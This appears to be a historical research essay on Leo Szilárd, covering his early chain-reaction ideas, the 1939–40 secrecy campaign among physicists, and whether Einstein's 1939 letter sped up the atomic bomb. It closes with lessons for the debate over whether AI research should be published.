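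The first of these points is a good one. Szilárd described the idea in person to the physicists G. P. Thomson and Patrick Blackett, among others, and as far as anyone knows he didn't mention double neutrons to them. Blackett told him he would have no luck with "such fantastic ideas" in England, though a Russian government might pay for them. But Wellerstein's main argument doesn't depend on the mistakes. Anyone who heard the idea could ask which element would work, and by his own account Szilárd had one candidate, beryllium, which he had not yet tested. The mistakes do affect how much credit he deserves. The point about drafting helps him only a little there, because he built his worked examples on particles he had no evidence for.

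The popular version of the story makes Szilárd look more far-sighted by merging two periods. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes straight from the street corner in 1933 to Fermi's reply of "Nuts!", and describes Hitler as Germany's new chancellor when Fermi suggested publishing. That conversation took place in early 1939, when Hitler had been in power for six years. By then chemists had observed fission, so Szilárd could point to a known reaction and ask whether it gave off neutrons. Fermi's doubts in 1939 therefore don't show whether a physicist should have believed Szilárd in 1934.

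The supplement concludes that people can sometimes see a drastic technology coming before everyone else does. It also warns that people can always find plausible arguments against true claims. That's correct, but they can also find plausible arguments for false ones, as Szilárd did with beryllium.

### What did he actually predict?

In MIRI's summary of Grace's study, Szilárd's successful predictions include the chain reaction, the part nuclear bombs could play in the conflict with Germany, and their power, which he expected to be thousands of times that of ordinary bombs.

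Szilárd's predictions deserve different amounts of credit. He could predict the size of the explosion without knowing the mechanism, because physicists already knew that nuclear reactions release hundreds of thousands of times more energy per atom than chemical ones, whichever element is involved. His prediction about Germany seems to date mostly from 1939. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilárd was less worried about the Germans in 1933 and 1934, when a world war wasn't yet an obvious consequence of Hitler, and probably didn't think anyone was working on his idea.

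Szilárd's most important prediction, that a chain reaction was possible, was also the one he had the least evidence for. It was more than a lucky guess, because he knew what to look for and why it would be important, but he had no good grounds for thinking it existed. In a 1960 draft of his memoirs, *England 1933*, he called the possibility "a sort of obsession" and admitted that his first hunches were wrong.

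Szilárd may also have missed uranium because he trusted experts. In 1934 Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding uranium with neutrons and splitting it without realising. Szilárd had planned to test every element for extra neutrons, which uranium gives off when it splits. The reader who challenged Wellerstein thought Szilárd left uranium alone because such good physicists had already studied it. If so, he relied on Fermi's work even though he had earlier refused to take Rutherford's word.

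The obsession did prove useful in January 1939. When Wigner told him about fission, Szilárd saw at once that the fragments would have too many neutrons for their charge and ought to emit some. He also knew of a suitable neutron source for testing this. In the summer of 1934, still hoping to find a use for beryllium, he and a young hospital physicist named T. A. Chalmers had shown that it emits neutrons when exposed to radium's gamma rays. Because these neutrons are slow and fission neutrons are fast, an experimenter can tell them apart. Szilárd had a block of beryllium sent over from Oxford and used it in his March experiment with Zinn. Fermi's own experiment had not worked well with a source of fast neutrons, so he borrowed Szilárd's source.

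Szilárd's preparation helped even though the theory behind it was wrong. This is good evidence for working on a problem early, but weaker evidence for trusting the predictions of people who do.

### One warning in fifty

Someone deciding whether to heed the next early warning would want to know how often such warnings are right. Suppose one speculative warning in fifty proves correct. This number and those that follow are invented for illustration.

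If the listener already knows that one in fifty warners is right, Szilárd's success doesn't change the next warner's chance, which is still 2 per cent. But if the listener thinks the rate is equally likely to be one in fifty or one in five, picking a past warner at random and finding that he was right would raise the probability of the higher rate from 50 to 91 per cent.

But people tell Szilárd's story because he was right, so he is not a random pick from everyone who gave a warning. If a hundred people have given warnings, the chance that at least one of them was right is 87 per cent at the lower rate and almost 100 per cent at the higher one. A listener would therefore expect to hear a story like Szilárd's at either rate, and learning that such a person exists raises the probability of the higher rate only from 50 to about 54 per cent.

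A warner's record on other questions might help more. By his own account, Szilárd moved all his money from Germany to Switzerland in 1930, after the German banker Hjalmar Schacht said that Germany could pay no reparations unless it got its colonies back. When Oxford offered him a fellowship, he wrote to Polanyi that he would stay in England until one year before the war and then move to New York. People passed the letter around as a joke. He arrived in January 1938, twenty months before the war began. If a record like this were three times as common among warners who are right as among those who are wrong, it would raise his chance of being right from 2 per cent to about 6. But Szilárd's record comes mostly from his own memories, and people remember their good forecasts better than their bad ones.

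A 2 per cent chance can still be worth acting on if acting is cheap. If discovering the chain reaction early would have been worth £1 million to Britain, a warning with a 2 per cent chance of being right was worth £20,000. A £100,000 research programme would have been a bad bet until the chance reached 10 per cent, which even Fermi allowed once he knew about fission. But Szilárd actually asked for only £2,000. That would have been worth paying as long as the search had better than a one in ten chance of finding the right element, assuming one existed. Wellerstein doubts that Szilárd was much of an experimenter, but Szilárd planned to hire somebody to go through all 92 elements, including uranium.

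Any decision to pursue Szilárd's idea had to account for the harm that success might do, since an early discovery could have helped Germany more than Britain. Keeping the idea secret didn't carry that risk, so the War Office could reasonably have thought that Szilárd was almost certainly wrong and still kept his specification secret.

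## Did the secrecy campaign slow Germany?

Szilárd first proposed in 1935 that nuclear physicists keep dangerous results among themselves, before they had any. The discovery of fission led to such results, and from January 1939 to the summer of 1940 he tried to keep them from Germany. The secrecy could have slowed the German project only if it hid something that German physicists needed and would not soon have found for themselves. The main account of the campaign is *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a historian's reconstruction from interviews and the scientists' papers.

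### Szilárd's letter and the first Paris paper

Szilárd thought Fermi and Joliot-Curie were the physicists most likely to look for neutrons from uranium. Fermi's answer to the idea of secrecy was "Nuts!" In late January a telegram from Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie, reached Columbia, where a secretary opened it by mistake. As Szilárd remembered it, the telegram said that Joliot-Curie's experiments were secret. Szilárd guessed correctly that the Paris group was working on fission, and he decided to write to Joliot-Curie.

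Szilárd had been worrying about chain reactions for five years, but his letter to Joliot-Curie of 2 February was surprisingly timid. He began by saying he was writing only because of the "remote possibility" that he would have to send a cable in some weeks, which the letter would help Joliot-Curie understand. He mentioned bombs that would be especially dangerous "in the hands of certain governments". But he asked for no promise, and said physicists in New York had not yet decided whether to hold anything back.

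Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie. He said he was studying fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, and did not mention secrecy. So the French had a vague letter from Szilárd, who had no job, and another from Fermi, a Nobel Prize winner who was evidently a competitor. When no cable came, they assumed Szilárd had dropped the idea. On 18 March *Nature* published their finding that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits.

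The Columbia physicists had submitted their own papers on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilárd and Edward Teller then met Fermi in Washington and argued for holding the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but said he would accept the majority's view. He arranged for the *Physical Review* to delay printing. Then they heard about the French paper, and Fermi said there was nothing left to hide.

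Szilárd disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. If each fission releases two neutrons on average, more than half of them must split another nucleus for the reaction to grow. That threshold falls to 40 per cent if each fission releases 2.5, which is about the true number, and to 29 per cent if it releases 3.5. The Columbia group estimated about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible.

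He also argued that if the Americans kept quiet, Joliot-Curie would have to join them, since they could read his results and he could not read theirs. This assumes that Joliot-Curie's team wanted American data more than they wanted to publish first. The French were hoping to raise money for industrial atomic power, and would have benefited if their competitors did not publish.

### Why the agreement collapsed

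On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and close friend of Halban, sent Halban a cable that he had drafted with Szilárd. They proposed that physicists keep sending papers to the journals, but that the journals delay printing them. The submissions would establish who had found what first, which addressed the worry about credit. Meanwhile laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts.

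Many people agreed. In England, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support and expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington, which had also seen neutrons from uranium, said it would hold back future papers. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States, was part of the plan.

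Niels Bohr, who was visiting America, had doubts about the campaign. According to Weart, he didn't think fission could cause a devastating explosion, and he thought it would be hard to hide important results from military experts. He still drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to wait before publishing, though he seems not to have posted it immediately. According to Ord, Bohr also objected on principle, because he believed science had to be completely open and rise above national disputes, and he saw secrecy as a grave threat to this. Someone with that belief might accept a short delay in an emergency, but would have good reason to fear that it could lead to lasting secrecy.

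The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They had learned that an American news service had reported the Carnegie group's work in February. This was partly a misunderstanding, because that group had seen only the few neutrons that emerge some seconds after fission, which can't sustain a chain reaction. But the news service had also described the French discovery as a confirmation of the American one, which presumably made the French less willing to wait. Szilárd explained the mistake and asked again. Joliot-Curie cabled back that he thought they should publish now.

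His group had other reasons. They expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany anyway, and thought a bomb was many years away. They also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were promoting. Weart thinks a letter from Fermi, Bohr or a leading American would have seemed more plausible. Joliot-Curie wrote to Szilárd on 19 April that he agreed with the principle, but that an agreement would have to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

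George Pegram, the head of Columbia's physics department, decided to let the papers appear. Szilárd recalled that another mistake had influenced Pegram. Isidor Rabi had found that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, already knew the Columbia results, and concluded that they were no longer secret, but Szilárd himself had told Goldhaber about them in confidence.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission, which was too high and made a chain reaction look considerably easier than it is. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. According to Ord, officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and started a secret project immediately afterwards. In Britain, G. P. Thomson warned his government.

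Weart says that the campaign came "within an inch of success" and then failed disastrously. The failure is easier to accept than the near success, because even a complete agreement could not have hidden the idea. Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction independently within about a week of learning of fission. In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of reactions to the discovery, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge in 1939, though most nuclear physicists thought building one was a job for the next generation.

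An agreement to withhold results could have hidden the measurement that made officials take the idea seriously. Few laboratories were equipped to make it, and Weart found that only Paris and Columbia were trying. But German physicists could probably have made it themselves within months, so secrecy might have delayed the German project until around the outbreak of war in September.

### The journals close in 1940

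In July 1939 Szilárd wrote to Joliot-Curie that nobody had yet raised "the really dangerous questions", and that it might be possible to set up "a second line of defense" later. He was right about the questions, because nobody had yet shown in print that a reactor would work, what it should contain, or how small a bomb could be.

The first paper Szilárd held back was his own. In February 1940 he finished detailed calculations showing that a reactor of uranium and graphite would probably work, sent them to the *Physical Review*, and asked it to delay publication. By his own account, he then used the paper to put pressure on Washington, where the Uranium Committee was doing almost nothing. He and Einstein let the White House know that he would publish unless the government asked him not to and was willing to take some action. He may have been bluffing, but such a threat from the main advocate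 of secrecy suggests that he was as worried about American slowness as about German readers.

The government left secrecy to the scientists. At the committee's meeting on 27 April, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that they censor themselves as they thought necessary. Szilárd had already told the committee's chairman that young physicists should not have to give up publications without compensation, and proposed a fund to supplement their salaries. That spring he persuaded Herbert Anderson, one of Fermi's graduate students, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. A month before Germany invaded France, he also wrote to Joliot-Curie again, mentioning reports that Germany was now suppressing work on uranium and asking whether the French had changed their minds.

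Fermi and Anderson had meanwhile measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Fermi lost his temper when Szilárd suggested keeping the value secret, but he kept it quiet after Pegram asked him to. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilárd a paper on getting atomic energy from uranium-238. Szilárd wrote back that his own paper was secret, which gave the impression of an official scheme that did not yet exist. Turner then asked the journal to delay publishing his paper.

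One important result was published despite the secrecy campaign. On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had made a new element, neptunium, by bombarding uranium with neutrons. Physicists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin who had often discussed secrecy with Szilárd and Wigner, was writing to journal editors. He asked them to send any paper on fission, before printing it, to a subcommittee on uranium that he chaired at the National Research Council. The subcommittee would clear harmless papers for publication and circulate the rest privately, and Breit expected to publish those later with their original dates.

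The editors agreed, and within weeks Breit's group controlled everything American physicists published on fission. Ernest Lawrence wrote that he would have opposed this six months earlier, but that they were now "essentially on a war basis". The plan was close to the one Szilárd and Weisskopf had sent to Paris. It succeeded partly because France was collapsing, and partly because Breit held an official position and needed agreement from only a few editors, rather than from every laboratory. When Glenn Seaborg's group in California discovered plutonium that winter, they sent two letters to the *Physical Review*. Jeremy Bernstein notes in *Secrets* that the details did not come out until after the war.

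### Fermi's graphite

The graphite measurement is usually the main evidence given for the campaign's success. A moderator slows neutrons, and it is useless if it absorbs many of them. Fermi and Anderson found that the carbon in graphite absorbs extremely few. The practical alternative was heavy water, which contains a rare heavy form of hydrogen.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Germany by placing a neutron source inside a sphere of it and measuring how far the neutrons spread. The absorption is inversely proportional to the square of this distance. According to *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor work in different countries, Bothe measured about 35 centimetres, when the correct distance was about 50. That made graphite seem to absorb twice as many neutrons as it should, and the Germans gave up on it as a moderator.

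The German physicists turned to heavy water, most of which came from a single plant in Norway. Germany captured the plant, but the Allies repeatedly sabotaged it and destroyed its stocks, and the physicists never had enough. Weart therefore thought that publishing Fermi's value might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord says that keeping it secret probably forced Germany to rely on its vulnerable supply of heavy water.

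Ord also gives a reason for doubt. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and the Germans don't appear to have noticed. They might still have noticed a paper by Fermi, which would have had more readers, but they already had access to much of what he was hiding.

*Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) casts doubt on the story of Bothe's mistake. It recalculates the results in the German reports with modern data, and points out that Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German project, had predicted in 1939 that carbon would absorb few neutrons. His figure was 3 millibarns, close to the modern value of 3.2. To check this prediction, Bothe measured 9.2 for his graphite, subtracted 1.7 for the impurities he could find, and concluded that the value for pure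 carbon was 7.5.

Bothe had missed the boron in his graphite. A boron atom captures more than 200,000 times as many neutrons as a carbon atom, so about five boron atoms in a million are enough to double graphite's absorption. He looked for impurities by burning the graphite and testing the ash, but some of the boron escapes as a gas when graphite burns, which scientists did not fully understand until the 1950s. Heisenberg later blamed air between the bricks. Park and colleagues calculate that even 1 per cent of air would have pushed the result to 17.7.

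A few months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen found about seven boron atoms per million in the same kind of graphite. So someone in Germany had explained Bothe's result without Fermi's help, though Bothe apparently never heard about it directly.

The larger problem was supply. Fermi's best graphite was made from unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. The leading German manufacturer used American coke until imports stopped in January 1940, then had to switch to worse materials. Heating graphite to very high temperatures removes many impurities but not boron. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was wrong about carbon but right that German graphite was impractical for a reactor.

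If this account is correct, German physicists would have learned from Fermi's paper that a graphite reactor was possible, but they would still have lacked the graphite to build one. The paper might have led them to look for better graphite. A manager at the German manufacturer claimed in 1947 that it could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940, but that would have met little of the need, since the American programme used about 2,000 tonnes.

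### Turner's letter and Szilárd's own paper

When uranium-238, the common form of uranium, absorbs a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which turns into neptunium and then into the element now called plutonium. Turner predicted that plutonium would split as readily as uranium-235, and he saw it as a way to get energy from uranium-238.

According to Ord, Szilárd saw a more useful point, which was that plutonium can be separated from uranium chemically because it is a different element. Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical, so separating them means sorting atoms by a tiny difference in weight. Separating uranium later took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, while the plant that produced plutonium took 20 per cent.

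Turner's letter would have been a valuable clue in May 1940, but German physicists had the same idea by July. They later looked for plutonium and found none, because their neutron sources were too weak. Making it in quantity required a working reactor, which they never had. So withholding the letter probably kept the idea from Germany for a couple of months, and Germany never got far enough to use it.

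The paper Szilárd withheld himself may have been a more important secret. A reactor works much better with lumps of uranium spaced through the moderator than with a uniform mixture. In a mixture, neutrons keep running into uranium-238 while they are still slowing down, and it absorbs many of them at those speeds. With lumps, most neutrons slow down in the graphite between them. Szilárd had worked out the best arrangement, a regular lattice of uranium spheres, in July 1939, and his paper of February 1940 presumably relied on it. Ord's dates show how slowly other countries got there:

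| Idea | United States | Germany | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite can work as a moderator | Spring 1940 | Rejected it in 1941 | Measured it correctly by 1940, but assumed a uniform mixture |
| Uranium in a lattice | July 1939 | First tried it in February 1945 | 1943, after help from spies |
| Plutonium for a bomb | May 1940 | July 1940 | 1943, from spies |

For most of the war the Germans arranged their uranium in layers rather than a lattice, which Ord thinks undoubtedly slowed them. Their first lattice came very close to a self-sustaining reaction, a few weeks before Allied troops arrived. A lattice would have helped them with either heavy water or graphite. It was also easy to find once someone knew to look for it. Soviet physicists discovered it almost as soon as they began to consider anything other than a uniform mixture. A single published paper on the lattice might therefore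 have saved Germany years, if German physicists had read it.

This argument is speculative, and the Germans might have ignored Szilárd's paper as they ignored the Soviet paper on graphite. It is still probably the best argument that the campaign slowed Germany, and it concerns a paper he could withhold without having to persuade anyone else.

### What secrecy cost

Secrecy kept results from friends as well as enemies. Britain also wrongly rejected graphite as a moderator, and held that view until the Americans corrected it. British physicists did not work out the plutonium idea until early 1941, months after the Germans.

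Ord reports that the silence also alerted Soviet physicists, who realised the United States must be working on a bomb when the names of prominent physicists and chemists disappeared from the journals. He dates this to 1940, which seems early, since Breit's scheme began only that summer. In the usual version, a young physicist, Georgy Flerov, noticed the gap in early 1942 and wrote to Stalin. Either way, the gap in the journals revealed the existence of a secret that Breit's committee was trying to protect. Belfield lists a sudden silence like this among the signs of a sprint.

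Something similar happened in August 1945, when the US government released the Smyth Report, an official history of the project. The first edition had a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which the products of fission choke the reaction, but the government removed that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and concluded from the missing sentence that the problem was important.

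Szilárd's appeals for secrecy may also have spread the idea of a bomb, since it is hard to ask people to keep quiet about one without making them think about it. Wellerstein told Grace that the 1939 campaign failed but got other physicists thinking about weapons and atomic power.

The longest-lasting harm came from the secrecy arrangements. Wellerstein describes how individual restraint in 1939 became censorship by the physics journals, then government secrecy under civilian scientists, and by 1943 military secrecy. The people who set this up thought it would be temporary, and even the military planners expected most of it to end soon after the war, but it never did. The Army classified Szilárd's own petition in 1945, and he later argued strongly for open publication. Bohr's fear was justified, though Szilárd is responsible for at most some of this, since the government would surely have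 imposed secrecy on a bomb project without him.

### Three verdicts, and the debate about publishing AI research

Grace, Ord and Wellerstein all think the campaign mattered, but for different reasons. In MIRI's summary, Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed Germany in expectation, though perhaps without much effect, and that his efforts seem to have encouraged other attempts at secrecy. Ord counts the silence about graphite and plutonium among Szilárd's successes, but admits in a note that publishing the graphite result might not have helped Germany. Wellerstein calls the campaign Szilárd's most important role, ahead of the patent and the letter to Roosevelt, because it got scientists thinking concretely about secrecy and created lasting institutions. Those reasons could hold even if the campaign did not slow Germany at all.

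Grace's verdict fits the evidence best. In 1940 nobody in New York could have known that German graphite contained too much boron, or that German physicists would overlook the Soviet paper. Holding back a few papers did little harm at the time and might have prevented a disaster. In hindsight, the case that graphite secrecy slowed Germany looks weaker than it did when Weart wrote, and the Germans would have learned little from Turner's letter that they didn't soon work out themselves. The remaining candidate is secrecy about the lattice, which neither Grace nor Ord relies on.

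People concerned about AI have drawn on this episode since at least the 2010s, because AI researchers face a similar choice about results that could help a careless or hostile developer. Grace's findings offer them a cautious precedent for withholding some results. Some posters on AI risk forums have quoted a more dramatic version from Richard Rhodes's history, in which secrecy came just in time to deny the Germans a cheap moderator. Park and colleagues' work undermines that version, so an argument for withholding AI research shouldn't rely on it.

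Ord, who wrote for the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that one of the most important secrets about the atomic bomb was that it could work. Governments were reluctant to spend heavily on something that might fail, and the Soviet Union expanded its programme as soon as Hiroshima had removed the doubt. On this view, an AI developer who withholds a method but announces its results may already have given away the most valuable information, because a competitor then knows that money spent looking for the method won't be wasted.

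Ord also remarks that Fermi and Joliot-Curie had a conflict of interest, since they wanted to publish discoveries they had worked hard for. Scientists who kept quiet in 1939 were giving something up, which made their worry easier to believe. Ord expects that companies may develop the next such technology, and a company often profits from keeping its methods secret. Joliot-Curie published despite Szilárd's warnings, and outsiders have even less reason to believe a company that says a result is too dangerous to publish than he had to believe Szilárd.

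## Did the 1939 letter speed up the bomb, and was it reasonable to send it?

The backfire reading is right only if the 1939 letter sped up the bomb. If the United States would have had the bomb by the summer of 1945 anyway, the letter made no difference to the timing, however wrong Szilárd was about Germany. Most people assume the letter did speed up the bomb. According to the Library of Congress's *Einstein's Fateful Letter* (2020), it led to the Manhattan Project and the first two atomic weapons. *Dawn of a Thousand Sun*, an essay in counterfactual history, describes the letter as setting off a slow "chain reaction" that ended at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

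The American government helped to spread this story. Wellerstein (2014) points out in *A bomb without Einstein?* that many early copies of the official Smyth Report came with a loose copy of the letter inside. The public knew Einstein as a genius and a pacifist, so his apparent approval made the bomb easier to defend. The story also suited Einstein, because it made him seem more important and so more worth listening to. These motives help to explain why people believe the story without much evidence, though they don't make it false.

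### A committee with $6,000

The letter did lead to the Uranium Committee. Alexander Sachs wanted to deliver it in person so that Roosevelt would hear it read aloud. At their meeting on 11 October, he read from his own cover letter, according to OSTI's *Einstein's Letter (1939)*. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The S-1 Committee* (2017) reports that Roosevelt replied, "what you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up", and told his aide that this required action. The committee met ten days later.

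Einstein (1945) wrote in *Einstein's Second Letter to President Roosevelt* that appointing the committee had "started the Government's activity in this field". This is nearly right, but Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* dates the first contact with the government to March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia telephoned the Navy Department and arranged for Fermi to speak to its representatives. They expressed interest and asked him to keep them informed, but nothing else came of it. The Smyth Report credits a small group of foreign-born physicists around Szilárd with most of the early pressure on the government, because their American-born colleagues were so unused to military work that they hardly realised what needed doing.

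Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired the committee, and its other two members were an Army colonel and a Navy commander. Its first discussion seems to have followed a memorandum by Szilárd. On 1 November the committee told Roosevelt that both atomic power and an atomic bomb were possible, and recommended buying 4 tons of graphite and 50 tons of uranium oxide. In February 1940 the Army and Navy provided $6,000.

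By late April the committee had also heard that a large section of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now working on uranium, which was the kind of news the letter had warned of. The members generally felt that the work should go faster, but they made no definite recommendation because they were waiting for Columbia to finish measuring how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Even evidence of a German project didn't hurry the committee, so the fear of one that Szilárd had raised in 1939 was evidently not having much effect on its pace.

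In June 1940 Roosevelt put the committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, led by Vannevar Bush. Bush suspected that uranium would produce power but no weapon, and moved cautiously. Columbia got a contract for $40,000 that November. A year later the government had approved sixteen projects worth about $300,000, while the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a budget of several million dollars.

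Ord puts total American spending at $15 million for the three years up to September 1942 and $1.8 billion for the three years after that. Even the $15 million overstates the committee's activity, since nearly all of it must have been spent after November 1941. Over the later three years, the programme spent an average of $300,000 every four and a half hours. Money is only a rough measure, because the early work consisted of measurements that needed time and skill more than cash, but nobody was building a bomb at that stage.

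### The report in Briggs's safe

By early 1941 the American committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but unlikely to be ready soon. It had overlooked a bomb that used fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235. American physicists were still thinking about bombs that used slow neutrons, which would fizzle, and they did not consider the alternative until the British told them about it.

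In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only "something like a pound or two" of uranium-235. The year before, Francis Perrin in Paris had published an estimate of 44 tons of uranium, or 13 with a casing to reflect neutrons. Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led the British government to set up the MAUD Committee, which reported in July 1941 that a uranium bomb was practicable and would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. It estimated that a factory able to make ten bombs a year would cost $20 million.

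The Americans eventually spent more than forty times that on their uranium plants. The report's estimate of the explosion was much closer, at about a quarter of the Hiroshima bomb's power. The low cost estimate presumably made the report more persuasive than an accurate one would have. Bush also underestimated the cost when he asked for a bomb programme in late 1942. He expected it to cost $400 million, and it cost about $2 billion.

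The British sent their findings to Washington and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States in the summer of 1941 to find out why. He discovered that Briggs, whom he called "inarticulate and unimpressive", had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee. Oliphant took the case to Ernest Lawrence in California, and Lawrence and others brought it to Bush. Szilárd later said that if Congress knew the true history of the project, it would create a medal for "meddling foreigners" and give the first one to Oliphant. Szilárd had an obvious claim to that medal himself, so his crediting Oliphant carries some weight.

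Bush took the question to Roosevelt in October and got approval for a larger programme. He took control of the research away from the old committee, a move that Wellerstein, speaking to Grace, called "something of a coup". The reorganised group first met on 18 December, eleven days after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. During 1942 Bush and his deputy, James Conant, saw that the group could not handle construction on the scale required, and they turned to the Army. General Groves took charge in September.

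The Atomic Archive's text of the Smyth Report gives Oliphant a smaller part. It says that Bush and Conant saw a draft of the British report informally that summer, and mentions Oliphant's visit only as prompting one of many discussions. It also describes a separate review by the American National Academy of Sciences, which Briggs himself had requested in the spring. The reviewers did not have the British report, and by November they too were fairly optimistic. American scientists might therefore have reached the same conclusion without Britain, although Bush and Conant asked for the third and most encouraging review partly because they knew what the British thought. Henry Smyth, who wrote this official history, had joined the uranium committee in 1941, so he may have judged it more kindly than Oliphant did.

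None of this British work depended on Einstein's letter. But Frisch and Peierls, who were in Birmingham, had also written out of fear of Germany. In their memorandum, they argued that no shelter would protect people from a German atomic bomb, that the best reply was the threat of a similar one, and that Britain should therefore start production as quickly as possible. The backfire reading is therefore right that a warning about Hitler sped up the American bomb, but most of that effect came from the memorandum rather than Einstein's letter.

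### What would have happened without the letter

Four people who have looked into this seem to disagree, but they are mostly judging different things:

| Source | What it judges | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Wellerstein | The letter's effect on when the bomb was ready | Probably very little |
| MIRI, summarising Grace | The Uranium Committee's effect on the later acceleration | It does not appear to have caused it |
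| Ord | Who first got the government involved | Szilárd played the largest role, with quite limited results |
| *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield) | Everything the scientists did, both advocacy and work | It brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade |

Someone could accept all four, because Szilárd may have done more than anyone else to get the government involved even if its involvement made little difference until the British report arrived. Belfield himself told a reader that the United States "didn't really do anything from 1939 until 1941".

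Wellerstein's verdict goes furthest. He told Grace that if nobody had sent the letter, a committee like the one it prompted would have appeared elsewhere in the government. The Naval Research Laboratory was already interested in uranium, and Bush's organisation would certainly have taken it up in 1940. This is plausible, but he admits that it is speculation and that he puts the point more strongly than most historians do.

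He also mentions the best remaining argument for the letter's importance. The committee kept some scientists involved in uranium research who might otherwise have moved to other war work, particularly radar, which had far more money. If Fermi's group had scattered in 1940, Bush would have had fewer people and results to build on in late 1941, and the bomb might have come some months later. Even a short delay could have mattered, because Japan announced its surrender nine days after Hiroshima. The war could have ended without atomic bombs, or gone on until they were ready.

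The letter could also have delayed the bomb. It led Roosevelt to put Briggs in charge of uranium work, and Ord describes the result as a badly run committee with few resources. Without Briggs, the British reports might have gone to someone who read them. It is hard to be confident of this because Bush was also cautious, and was in charge of the work for more than a year before he pushed it. Ord lists Bush among the people who blocked the programme, while Wellerstein calls him probably the most important single person in getting it started, and both descriptions are fair because they apply to different years.

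On this evidence the letter's effect on the date of the bomb was probably small, and it isn't even certain which way it went.

### The reactor, and everybody else's work

Szilárd also helped to build the bomb in ways that didn't depend on the letter. He worked out the lattice of uranium and graphite that the Chicago reactor used. He also worked with the graphite suppliers, a collaboration that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History credits with finding and reducing the boron that spoiled ordinary graphite. Germany never solved this problem, so this work may have been his most valuable practical contribution.

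Szilárd's reactor work probably had more effect on how many bombs there were than on when the first one was ready. Reactors make plutonium, which the Americans used in the first test and at Nagasaki. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium-235, which comes from separation plants and needs no reactor. The two kinds of bomb were ready within days of each other. Without plutonium, the United States could still have bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, but it would have had enough uranium for only about one bomb every two months. With plutonium, it expected to have another bomb about ten days after Nagasaki and one more about ten days after that. The uranium bomb wasn't entirely independent of the reactor work, because reactors also helped physicists understand uranium. Fermi would probably have found a workable reactor layout without Szilárd.

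Belfield attributes the decade to the scientists as a group, and his best evidence is what happened in other countries. Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all considered building the bomb during the war, but saw that it would need enormous amounts of money, labour and scarce materials and would probably come too late. None of them launched a crash programme. He concludes that not sprinting was the natural choice, and that it took a great deal of effort to make the Americans sprint.

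But the other four countries were either much poorer than the United States or under attack, or both. By Ord's figures, the whole American programme cost about as much as nine days of the country's war spending. Belfield supposes that a peacetime Congress might have refused to pay for it. But one of his readers pointed out that in the fifteen years or so up to 1961, the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a nuclear-powered aircraft, with little prospect of success. That was after the bomb had made nuclear projects respectable, so it is only weak evidence of what would have happened without the bomb. If no scientists had pressed for the bomb or agreed to work on it, a delay of several years seems plausible. It is much harder to justify saying that Szilárd alone sped it up by that much, since he was one of thousands of such scientists.

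### What he could have known about Germany

Whether Szilárd acted reasonably is a separate question, because sending the letter could have been foolish even if it had no effect. His evidence in August 1939 included the discovery of fission in Berlin and the halt in sales of Czechoslovak uranium. The letter, as transcribed by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, also mentions that a son of the German under-secretary of state, von Weizsäcker, was attached to the Berlin institute that was repeating some of the American work.

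Germany's halt in uranium sales was suggestive at best, since a government might do that for many reasons. But the suspicion was correct, because the German War Office had started a secret project that spring. The letter's requests were also modest enough to be sensible even if a German bomb was quite unlikely.

The fear grew once the war began. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History describes a belief that Germany had a two-year head start and might have a usable bomb as early as 1942 or 1943. Ord thinks the threat was serious even in hindsight. Germany's project had more political backing early on than the American one. Germany spent more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project, so it could have afforded a bomb. In April 1942, three months before the Americans did, its physicists built a test reactor that produced more neutrons than it absorbed.

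Germany was short of scientists. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would win Nobel Prizes left soon after Hitler came to power, and so did half of the German nuclear physicists whose work others cited. Those who stayed seem never to have considered a bomb that used fast neutrons.

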